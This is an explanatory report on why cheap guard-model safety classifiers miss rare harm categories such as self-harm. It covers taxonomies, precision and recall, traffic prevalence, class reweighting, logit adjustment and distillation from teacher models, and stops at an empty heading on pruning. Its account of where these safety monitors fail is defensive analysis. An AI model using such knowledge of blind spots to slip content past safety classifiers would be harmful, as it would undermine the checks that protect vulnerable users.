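# Why cheap safety classifiers fail on rare harm categories

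## How guard models classify harm, and which harms are rare

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether a message to an AI system, or the system's answer, breaks a safety policy. It often also outputs which rule the text breaks. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to block requests, withhold answers, or trigger a milder response. Anthropic, for example, runs a small classifier over active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or a fictional scene centred on suicide, the site shows a banner pointing the user to a helpline.

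Screening of this kind has to cover every message, so operators want it to be cheap. Cheap classifiers are guard models small enough to run on all traffic, with a few million to about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Their average scores can come close to those of much larger models, but a classifier with a good average may detect one kind of harm reliably and miss most of another, which may be both severe and rare. The evidence on how often this happens, and why, is mixed. Some rare kinds of harm are easy to detect, and some common ones are hard.

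### From a message to a verdict

Every guard model starts from a policy that divides harm into categories, such as hate, self-harm or threats of violence. The list of categories and their definitions is called a taxonomy, and taxonomies differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, several of which are more serious versions of others, such as "hate/threatening" for "hate" and "sexual/minors" for "sexual". Llama Guard 3, a family of open guard models from Meta, uses 14. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, made by grouping the 12 hazards of a public industry standard.

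Two of their classifiers are small encoders, networks that process a whole text in one pass and turn it into a list of numbers. Seven outputs, one per category, each compute a raw number $z_k$ from that list. A sigmoid function, $s_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, converts each raw number into a score between 0 and 1. The software then flags every category whose score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. In an invented example, a message threatening a neighbour scores 0.81 for physical harm, 0.22 for illicit acts and less than 0.1 for the other five categories, so the verdict is "unsafe", with the code for physical harm. The seven scores are independent and need not add up to 1, so the same message can be flagged for two categories.

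The classifier has no output for "safe". It treats a message as safe when it flags no harm category, so a harmful message it fails to recognise gets the same result as a harmless one. In tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues, when their models erred on harmful text, they usually flagged nothing and much less often flagged the wrong category.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave each of eight categories its own small network on top of a shared language model, because the categories interfered with one another when a single network produced all eight outputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) puts the category names into the input along with the message, so an operator can choose among the supported checks at run time. It also has an explicit "benign" label, and if no label scores at least 0.5, it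 chooses the highest-scoring one.

A generative guard is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes how this works for Llama Guard. The operator's software builds a prompt that contains an instruction, the list of categories (with full definitions if the operator wants them) and the conversation, and asks the model to assess only the last message. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by category codes such as S1 or S11.

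That format yields a label but no score. As a workaround, according to the model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, developers can use the probability that the model assigns to its first word as an "unsafe" score and apply a threshold to it. In *Tutorial*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LuisVasquezBSC calculated this score for a harmless exchange about how to "kill a process in Linux" and got about 0.00004. But the score covers the whole verdict, not each category. The operator of an encoder who worries about missed self-harm can lower only the self-harm threshold, without retraining. A generative guard's standard output lacks the per-category scores needed to do this, and some software discards even the overall score. For example, the wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents on its page *Llama Guard* returns the category codes and leaves the score field empty.

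### Why the models are small, and how developers make them

Speed is the easiest reason for using a small classifier to measure. Cruz Filho and colleagues timed their classifiers on an ordinary six-core desktop processor, one message at a time. A network of about 4 million parameters took 0.4 milliseconds, an encoder of 66 million took 24, and a generative model of half a billion took 128. Guards with several billion parameters take seconds on such hardware. Graphics processors shorten these times but cost money, and the gap between designs remains. The 0.3-billion-parameter encoder of Zaratiana and colleagues handled up to 16 times as many messages per second as generative guards of 7 to 27 billion.

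Some operators also need the check to run locally, because they have no better hardware or because the data should not leave the device. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, shrank a guard to 440 megabytes and ran it on an Android phone's processor, where it began giving its verdict within 2.5 seconds.

Developers make such a model in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they take a network already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on labeled messages. Markov and colleagues did this with human annotators who followed detailed written definitions. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies a training signal that the small model (the student) learns to reproduce. The signal can be just a label. Cruz Filho and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, which took roughly eight hours on one small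 graphics card. They then corrected two of the teacher's known blind spots and trained their students on the resulting labels.

A student can also learn from more than labels. Fedorov and colleagues trained theirs to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which raised F1 (defined below) by 1.3 percentage points over plain fine-tuning. They also compressed the model by pruning a quarter of its layers and quantizing its weights from 16 bits each to 4, and they cut its output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 that a verdict needs.

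In practice the two methods overlap. Zaratiana and colleagues fine-tuned on an existing labelled dataset, but a large language model, GPT-4.1, had supplied the harm categories for its unsafe examples. A small guard's score on a category therefore often depends on how a larger model applied that category.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose people have labeled each of the 10,000 messages in a test set for whether it contains hate and whether it contains self-harm. The following invented counts show a classifier's results on those messages. "Harmless" here means only that the message does not belong to the category in that column.

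| | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 450 | 8 |
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 12 |
| Harmless, flagged | 50 | 2 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,450 | 9,978 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. It is 0.90 for hate (450 of 500) but only 0.40 for self-harm (8 of 20). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It is 0.90 for hate (450 of 500) and 0.80 for self-harm (8 of 10). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. It is about 0.5% for hate and 0.02% for self-harm, so by this measure the classifier looks better on self-harm.

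F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either is low. The classifier scores 0.90 on hate and 0.53 on self-harm. Macro-F1, the plain average over categories, is 0.72 and gives the 20 self-harm messages as much weight as the 500 hateful ones. Micro-F1, which is computed from the pooled counts of all categories, is 0.89. The same classifier can therefore look good or mediocre depending on which average its developer reports. Accuracy is even more misleading, since a classifier that never flagged self-harm would be right on 99.8% of these messages. Markov and colleagues had this problem when they audited their human annotators. Agreement rates were high however the annotators labelled the few harmful items, so the team switched to F1 on 20 items per category, ten drawn at random from those the annotators had labelled as harmful and ten from those the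 model scored above 50%.

These figures hold for only one threshold. If the operator lowers the self-harm threshold, the classifier might catch 14 of the 20 messages and wrongly flag 26 others, which raises recall to 0.70 and lowers precision to 0.35. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, summarizes how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of harmful items in the test set, here 0.002. AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of harmful items are therefore not directly comparable. A category can also have a respectable AUPRC but poor recall in use if the threshold is set too high.

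Published scores for Llama Guard 3 8B differ widely. Meta reports an F1 of 0.939, an AUPRC of 0.985 and a false-positive rate of 4% on its internal English test set, while Cruz Filho and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.556. Meta's F1 measures only how well the model separates safe from unsafe content, on a test that matches the model's own policy. The lower score measures how well it picks the right category out of seven, on prompts from outside Meta.

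### Rare in traffic, rare in training, and severe

A harm category can be rare in the messages people send or rare in a classifier's training data. Severity is a separate property, but discussions of "rare, severe harms" tend to conflate all three.

Prevalence is the share of real traffic that belongs to a category. The best-known figures come from Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, who sampled the prompts users sent to its models before ChatGPT existed. They found that 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. In a separate experiment, they labelled messages drawn at random from the same kind of traffic and compared them with messages selected with the help of an earlier version of the classifier, a method called active learning. The shares were as follows.

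| Category | Random sample | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Safe | 96.57% | 59.54% |

Self-harm makes up 0.09% of the random sample, about twice the headline figure of 0.04%, but the difference is probably noise. The experiment selected about 2,000 messages in each of three rounds, so 0.09% is roughly five messages and 0.03% is roughly two.

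More recent estimates draw on far more traffic and are similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The shares of users are higher. About 0.15% of people active in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

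*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can weaken people's own judgment, found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. A chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion at that rate.

The 0.04% and 0.05% figures count different things, so they are not good evidence of a stable rate of self-harm in chatbot traffic. The older category covers text that graphically describes or supports self-harm, while the newer one covers people who may be at risk themselves. OpenAI also warns that when events are this rare, small differences in method can change the reported number considerably. The estimates support only an order of magnitude, between one message in ten thousand and one in a thousand for the categories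 they cover.

Developers largely control how often a category appears in training data, whatever its share of live traffic. In the table above, active learning raised the share of hateful threats 22-fold. Self-harm was the scarcest harm category in the corpus of Cruz Filho and colleagues, but its roughly 1,300 examples still made up between one and two per cent of the corpus, many times its share of live traffic. Other hazards had so little public data that the team gave them no category of their own. It grouped child sexual abuse with other sexual content, and weapons of mass destruction with violence in general, so the classifier has no separate score for either that anyone could check.

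Severity is a judgment about how much damage one case can do, and it doesn't closely follow either count. In Markov and colleagues' random sample, sexual content involving minors was more common than hate of every degree. The unsafe prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, show a similar pattern. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, found them heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. None of the 68 prompts that the study took from the collection concerned weapons of mass destruction, which are as severe as anything in the taxonomy, or intellectual property, which is hardly severe.

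A cheap classifier may do badly on a category for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply. It may have had too few training examples to learn what distinguishes the category. Compression may have removed distinctions that the large model could make, especially in uncommon categories. The category may be poorly defined, so that no model of any size can separate it from harmless text or a neighboring category. Finally, the difficulty may come from the rarity of the harm in real traffic. When harmful messages are one in several thousand, even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than catches, and a threshold strict enough to prevent that misses much of the harm.

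## The explanation from too few training examples

Research on long-tail learning deals with training sets in which a few classes have most of the examples and many others, the long tail, have few. The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two problems. A network trained on such data is biased toward the common classes, and it has too few examples of the rare ones to learn what they look like. Simple arithmetic can correct much of the bias but can't make up for missing examples. A cheap classifier that misses self-harm may have either problem or both.

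### Why training on average error favors "safe"

In a hypothetical training set of 100,000 messages, 1,000 belong to a rare harm category. A classifier that never flags anything is wrong on only 1% of the messages. To do better, a classifier must flag more harmful messages than harmless ones, so it should flag a message only if it is more likely to be harmful than not. Ambiguous messages seldom meet that threshold when the category is rare, so the classifier with the lowest average error lets most of them through.

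In practice developers minimize a smoother quantity, the cross-entropy loss. For a message with score $s$, where $y$ is 1 if the message belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't, the loss is

$$\ell = -y\ln s-(1-y)\ln(1-s).$$

An untrained classifier that scores every message at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. One that scores every message at 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056, although its output doesn't depend on the message. So 92% of the possible improvement comes from learning that the category is rare. Training starts in that direction because the slope of the loss with respect to the raw number $z$ behind the score is $s-y$, the score minus the label. At a score of 0.5, the 99,000 harmless messages push scores down with a combined strength of 49,500, while the 1,000 harmful ones push them up with a strength of 500.

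This stops once every score is 0.01. The two forces are then equal, at 990 each, and the harmful messages account for 0.046 of the remaining loss of 0.056. From then on, the classifier can lower its loss only by telling harmful messages from harmless ones. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each score equals the true probability of harm. Even that ideal classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, passes a message with a 40% chance of being harmful, 40 times the average for the category.

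Long-tail researchers therefore usually judge a classifier by its balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes and so gives each class equal weight. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, define it for $L$ classes as

$$\mathrm{BER}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L}P(\text{wrong prediction}\mid \text{true class } y).$$

For a single harm category, balanced error is the average of the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false-positive rate. A classifier that never flags anything has a balanced error of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

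Minimizing balanced error lowers the cut-off from 50% to 1%. Each missed message adds 1/1,000 to the miss rate, and each false alarm adds 1/99,000 to the false-positive rate, so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. If $p$ is the true probability that a message is harmful, flagging it reduces balanced error when $99p > 1-p$, or $p$ is above 1%. Suppose that 5 in 100 messages reading "I can't do this anymore" are about self-harm. A classifier with a 50% cut-off flags none of them, while one that minimizes balanced error flags all 100, catching the five about self-harm and raising 95 false alarms.

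### Correcting for class frequency

Resampling changes how often each class comes up in training. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) write the probability of drawing from class $j$, which has $n_j$ examples, as

$$p_j=\frac{n_j^{\,q}}{\sum_i n_i^{\,q}}.$$

With $q=1$, every example is equally likely to be drawn, and 1% of the draws from the invented training set are harmful. With $q=0$, every class is equally likely, so half the draws are harmful and each harmful message is drawn 99 times as often as each harmless one. Square-root sampling, a common compromise, sets $q=1/2$, which makes about 9% of the draws harmful. None of these settings adds information, because the harmful draws always come from the same 1,000 messages.

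Class weighting leaves the data alone and multiplies the loss on harmful examples by a weight $w$. The usual choice is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, here 99. For messages with a true probability of harm $p$, the average weighted loss is $-wp\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is lowest at

$$s=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

This score reaches 0.5 when $p = 1/(1+w)$. With a weight of 99, the usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to the 1% cut-off on $p$ that minimizes balanced error. A developer who finds this too aggressive can use the square root of the weight instead.

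| Weight on harmful examples | True probability at which the score reaches 0.5 | Score when the true probability is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 50% | 0.05 |
| √99, about 10 | 9% | 0.34 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.84 |

Margin methods change the training loss so that a rare class's score must exceed the other classes' scores by a wider gap. In LDAM, a 2019 method, the gap depends only on the frequency $\pi$ of the correct class and grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$. Menon and colleagues showed that this rule needn't minimize balanced error, even with unlimited data. They proposed a gap that depends on both classes, $\ln(\pi_{\text{common}}/\pi_{\text{rare}})$, and proved that it does minimize balanced error with unlimited data. In the invented training set, this gap is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

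The same correction can wait until training is over. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given a message is proportional to $P(x\mid y)\,\pi_y$, where $P(x\mid y)$ measures how typical the message is of that class. Dividing by $\pi_y$ removes the effect of frequency. A network's raw scores, its logits, behave like logarithms of probabilities, so the division becomes a subtraction:

$$z_y' = z_y-\tau\ln\pi_y .$$

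This is logit adjustment. With $\tau=1$, the harmful class in the example gains 4.605 and the harmless class gains 0.010, so the relative shift is again $\ln 99$. With $\tau=1/2$, the shift is $\ln\sqrt{99}$, which corresponds to the damped weight. The adjustment uses the class frequency in the training data, not in live traffic.

Menon and colleagues tested the adjustment on image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-LT, a set of ten classes in which the largest has 100 times as many images as the smallest, it cut balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% without retraining. Choosing the best value of $\tau$ lowered the error to 19.1%. Tuning helps because the formula assumes well-calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of the items scored at 0.3 belong to the class, and neural networks' scores often aren't well calibrated.

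### Why reweighting acts much like moving the threshold

The formula for the weighted score can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=w\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Weighting multiplies the odds of every message by the same number, so it doesn't change the messages' ranking or the classifier's AUPRC. A classifier trained with a weight of 99 flags the same messages at a threshold of 0.5 as an unweighted one does at a threshold of 0.01.

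In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a theorem showing how to change the share of negatives in a training set so that a standard learning method makes the best decisions for given costs of error. Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013) proved in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* that, under mild conditions, thresholding a suitable probability estimate and training on a balanced loss both approach the best possible balanced performance as the amount of data grows.

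The equivalence is exact only when the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities and has enough data to learn them. A model that is too simple must make some errors, and weights can change which messages it gets wrong and therefore how it ranks messages. This is more likely to matter for a guard model with 4 million parameters than for one with 8 billion.

At the other extreme, a network can fit its training set so well that it classifies every example correctly. It then no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on another, so weighting the classes has almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data,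 most of the differently weighted networks were hard to tell apart. They agreed on 82% of test images on average, slightly more than networks that shared a weight but started from different random values (78%). The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a text encoder, to recognize paraphrases.

Later work examined when class weights affect the trained model. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyzed linear models and found that weights affect the speed of training if the model can separate the classes perfectly, and otherwise determine the intercept, a constant added to every score, which effectively shifts the threshold. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)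 reports the same. A guard model trained briefly or with such a penalty can therefore still respond to class weights, though perhaps not by the amount the formula predicts. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that, when only the last layer of a network is retrained, the best weight differs from the ratio of class frequencies and changes with the number of training samples.

For an operator, the threshold is the more predictable control, because its effect doesn't fade with longer training.

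### A wrong cut-off or a poor representation

Giving rare examples more weight or lowering the threshold can't help much if the classifier doesn't score harmful messages above harmless ones. Suppose the self-harm examples in a training set are all explicit, and a user writes about giving away belongings and saying goodbye. If the network's internal representation of that message is similar to its representation of ordinary talk about moving house, both get the same low score, and a threshold low enough to flag the first will also flag the second.

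To separate this problem from a wrong cut-off, Kang and colleagues trained a network normally, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer with every class equally likely to come up. Freezing the other layers kept the representation fixed, so any gain must have come from moving the boundaries between classes. They used ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. Retraining the last layer raised test accuracy on rare classes (under 20 training images) from 7.7% to 27.0% and lowered it on common classes (over 100) from 65.9% to 61.5%. Much of the rare-class failure was therefore due to misplaced boundaries, although a gap of more than 34 points remained between common and rare classes. Retraining the whole network in the same way gave worse results than retraining only the last layer, with 24.5% on rare classes and 55.4% on common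 ones.

Kang and colleagues got a more encouraging result on Places-LT, a set of photographs of scenes. They started from a network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, which has plenty of images for every class. Rescaling the last layer's weights raised accuracy on rare classes from 8.2% to 31.8% and lowered it on common ones from 45.7% to 37.8%, which reduced the gap from 37.5 points to 6. Guard models are more like this case, because they also start from networks pretrained on large general collections. But rescaling may not work for guard models, because it relies on common classes having larger weights in the last layer. Menon and colleagues found that this holds for one standard training algorithm, gradient descent with momentum, but not for another, Adam.

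More recent results are similar. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy with Balanced Softmax, which builds logit adjustment into the training loss. It also tests freezing the Balanced Softmax network and retraining its last layer on batches drawn evenly across classes. The table gives average percentage accuracy over three runs on test images from common classes, rare classes and all classes.

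| Benchmark | Training | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | Cross-entropy | 65.9 | 9.9 | 37.3 |
| | Balanced Softmax | 61.9 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| | Last layer retrained | 57.2 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 68.8 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| | Last layer retrained | 54.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Cross-entropy | 39.2 | 6.6 | 21.4 |
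| | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| | Last layer retrained | 26.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Balanced Softmax lowers accuracy on common classes by 2 to 5 points and raises it on rare ones by 10 to 16. Retraining has a worse trade-off. On ImageNet-LT, it lowers accuracy on common classes by 9 points and raises it on rare ones by 7, and overall accuracy falls. Terven and colleagues conclude that some of the rare-class error left after Balanced Softmax is in the last layer. This is plausible, but their second stage samples classes evenly and also keeps the frequency term in the loss, so in the ideal case it corrects for frequency twice. Part of the gain may come from pushing the decision boundaries past the balanced point, and on Places-LT the rare classes do end up with higher accuracy than the common ones.

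*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows more directly that a double correction can lower overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100-LT, its method with logit adjustment reached 62.4% accuracy on common classes and 26.1% on rare ones. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on common classes to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

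Signs of a poor representation also remain after rebalancing. Logit adjustment assumes that examples of a class look alike in training and in use, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of examples can't guarantee this. *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (De Alvis and Seneviratne, 2024) describes experiments in which the internal representations of rare classes were more spread out on new data than on training data, which indicates overfitting. *ELM* (Jitkrittum, Menon and colleagues, 2022) found that representations stayed diffuse after logit adjustment in a small artificial problem where 5% of the examples were in the rare class. The network still classified almost every test point correctly, so a diffuse representation is a warning sign but doesn't always cause errors.

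Comparing a network trained on long-tailed data with the same network trained on balanced data is one way to estimate what rebalancing leaves unsolved. By this measure, which De Alvis and Seneviratne take from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Balanced Softmax reached about 89% of the balanced-data accuracy on ImageNet-LT. The best method in the comparison, which combines several networks, reached about 93%.

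### Results on text, and what carries over to guard models

Most of this evidence comes from photographs that each belong to one class. Text classifiers, including guard models, often assign several labels at once, which makes resampling less useful. If a message contains both common harassment and a rare hateful threat, repeating it in training adds examples to both categories. *Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025) uses class weights for this reason, since they can apply to each label separately.

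*Multilingual Polarization Detection Using Transformer-Based Models with Class Weighting and Threshold Tuning* (2026) used weights and thresholds together to detect several kinds of divisive language. Its weights for English ranged from 1.73 for political content to 41.95 for content about gender and sexuality. After training, searching for the best threshold for each label raised macro-F1 by 0.87 to 5.98 points over a threshold of 0.5, so weighting alone hadn't produced the best cut-offs for F1. A weight of 41.95 moves the ideal cut-off to a true probability of about 2.3%, which suits balanced error but produces many false alarms. F1 penalizes those false alarms, so the search may have partly undone the weighting.

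Xiang, Yang and Shen (2026), in *AutoTail-BSFGM*, found modest gains from combining a mild correction for class frequency with a technique that makes training more robust to small input changes. They classified Chinese scientific papers into 13 broad fields by title. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, rose by 2.64 points on validation data and by 1.22 on a protected test set, where overall accuracy was flat or slightly lower. Because the method combines several changes, the gain can't be attributed to frequency correction alone. Xiang and colleagues kept the correction mild because in early trials the full version improved results on one part of the data and worsened them on another. Rare fields can share much of their vocabulary with common ones, and a strong correction then moves papers into the wrong field.

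Uncertain labels can also lead to overcorrection. In *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on examples that each had several candidate labels, only one of them correct. Even when they supplied the true class frequencies, a fixed logit adjustment pushed predictions too far toward rare classes. Guard datasets usually have one label per category instead of a list of candidates, but many of those labels come from another model and some are doubtful.

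Rare categories in guard datasets can also have many more examples than rare classes in the image benchmarks, which have about 20 images or fewer. Self-harm, the scarcest category in Cruz Filho and colleagues' data, has roughly 1,300 examples, which would make it a common class on CIFAR-100-LT. This weakens the case that such a category has too few examples but doesn't refute it, because self-harm is much broader than an image class such as "maple tree". The 1,300 messages might include hundreds of explicit requests and only a handful of indirect ones.

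An operator can tell which problem a classifier has from the scores of the harmful messages it misses. If most of them score just below the threshold and above nearly all harmless messages, the threshold is too high, and lowering it will catch them while flagging few harmless messages. If their scores are scattered among those of harmless messages, the classifier needs a better representation, which may require collecting or generating new examples.

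## The explanation from compression

Distillation, pruning and quantization are all designed to preserve a model's average behavior while making it smaller, and a rare category hardly affects that average. If a category makes up 0.1% of a test set and recall on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points. This is the strongest reason to expect shrinking a model to hurt performance most on rare categories.

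Recall could fall because the student model reproduces its teacher's errors, because the smaller network lacks the capacity for distinctions that are rarely needed, or because rounding the weights pushes borderline scores below the threshold. The evidence for each comes mainly from image classifiers.

### How a teacher's errors reach its student

A student often learns from the true labels and the teacher's probabilities together. For an example with true class $y$, let $p_k$ be the probability that the teacher gives to class $k$, and $q_k$ the probability that the student gives. The distillation loss, in the form used by Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, is

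$$\ell=-(1-\alpha)\ln q_y-\alpha\sum_k p_k\ln q_k .$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The loss is lowest when the student gives the true class a probability of $(1-\alpha)+\alpha p_y$ and every other class $k$ a probability of $\alpha p_k$.

The teacher's probabilities normally help because they carry more information than a label. If a teacher rates a message 70% harassment and 25% hateful threat, the student learns that the two categories are close. But the probabilities hurt training when the teacher assigns a high probability to the wrong category. Suppose a message hints at self-harm, and the teacher rates it 85% safe, 10% self-harm and 5% violence. The student's targets for this message depend on $\alpha$ as follows.

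| Weight on the teacher ($\alpha$) | Target for self-harm | Target for safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 42.5% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 85% |

The student learns the right answer only if $\alpha$ is below $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the teacher's probability for the wrong class minus its probability for the true class. Here $m$ is 0.75, so the limit is about 0.57.

Developers can soften the teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1. At $T=4$, the teacher's 85% for safe becomes 48% and its 10% for self-harm becomes 28%. With $\alpha=0.8$, the targets are then 38% for safe and 43% for self-harm, so the true class again has the highest target.

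Guard developers often have no true labels to mix in. Cruz Filho and colleagues, for example, trained their student models almost entirely on Llama Guard 3's labels, which is close to setting $\alpha=1$. When the teacher wrongly passes a harmful message, that message becomes a training example of "safe".

On image benchmarks, errors pass from teacher to student less directly. Both usually train on the same images, and a large teacher classifies nearly all of those correctly. Its errors appear on new images, and a student that successfully imitates it will probably do badly on the same classes. Lukasik and colleagues tested for this on CIFAR-100-LT by sorting the 100 classes into ten groups by teacher accuracy. In five groups, the teacher was on average more confident in a wrong class than in the true one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher in those groups. This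 is consistent with the student learning the teacher's errors but doesn't prove it, since a class can be hard for both networks independently.

### What distillation does to the worst classes

Lukasik and colleagues started with ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are about equally common. They distilled a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, into another ResNet-34. The student's average accuracy was 0.42 points higher than that of the same network trained only on true labels, but its accuracy on its ten worst classes was 2.60 points lower. They repeated the experiment with other network sizes, always comparing the student with an undistilled network of the same size.

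| Student layers | Teacher layers | Change, ten worst classes | Change, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 | 34 | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 | 50 | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 | 34 | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 | 50 | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 | 50 | −0.43 | +0.39 |

ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, so a loss of 2.6 points on ten classes is only 13 images out of 500. But all six pairs show a loss. Each baseline is as small as the student, so the losses come from learning from a teacher rather than from small size. The affected classes are hard rather than rare.

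The relevant benchmark for rarity is CIFAR-100-LT, where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Distilling a ResNet-56 into a network of the same size raised overall accuracy by 1 to 2 points but lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2 points. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.33% to 0.87%, so even the original network hardly ever recognized them. On the ordinary CIFAR-100, where classes are equal in size, even the worst class gained 3.3 points.

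However, rarity alone doesn't predict the damage. CIFAR-10-LT has the same 100-to-1 imbalance, but there distillation raised accuracy on the hardest class from 60.3% to 64.7%. Because it has only ten classes, the rarest still has about 50 training images, compared with 5 in CIFAR-100-LT. That may be enough for the teacher to learn the class and give the student useful probabilities.

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, got the opposite result on the same benchmark with the same type of network. Plain distillation cut accuracy on the worst class of CIFAR-10-LT from 57.3% to 36.7%. A likely reason for the difference is that their student learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, while Lukasik and colleagues mixed in the true labels. The two teams also tuned their networks differently. If the missing true labels explain the difference,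 the drop in accuracy is more relevant to guard models that learn only from a teacher's labels.

Other results are just as mixed. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, tested plain distillation on TinyImageNet-LT, a long-tailed dataset with 200 classes. With one small student, accuracy on the rarest third of classes fell from 4.7% to 3.4%, while overall accuracy rose slightly. With another student and the same teacher, accuracy on the rarest third rose from 4.7% to 5.6%. It also rose, from 40.0% to 41.7%, on a version of ImageNet with a milder imbalance of 20 to 1.

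In *SiNGER*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) distilled a large vision transformer into a small one. The student scored higher than an undistilled network of the same size on ImageNet (79.1% vs. 76.1%) but lower on iNaturalist 2019 (57.2% vs. 65.3%), a long-tailed collection of species photographs. The researchers attribute the lower score to the long tail, but the iNaturalist figure is an overall accuracy, so some of the loss could also come from common species.

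A high temperature softens the teacher's confident errors, but it also makes the student resemble the teacher more closely, class by class. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) compared a distilled ResNet-18 with an undistilled one and with its ResNet-50 teacher, counting the ImageNet classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes that differed from the undistilled student rose from 77 to 408, and the number that differed from the teacher fell from 314 to 86. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would differ by chance, so 77 is weak evidence of an effect, but 408 is much stronger. Some of the affected classes improved.

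### What pruning removes

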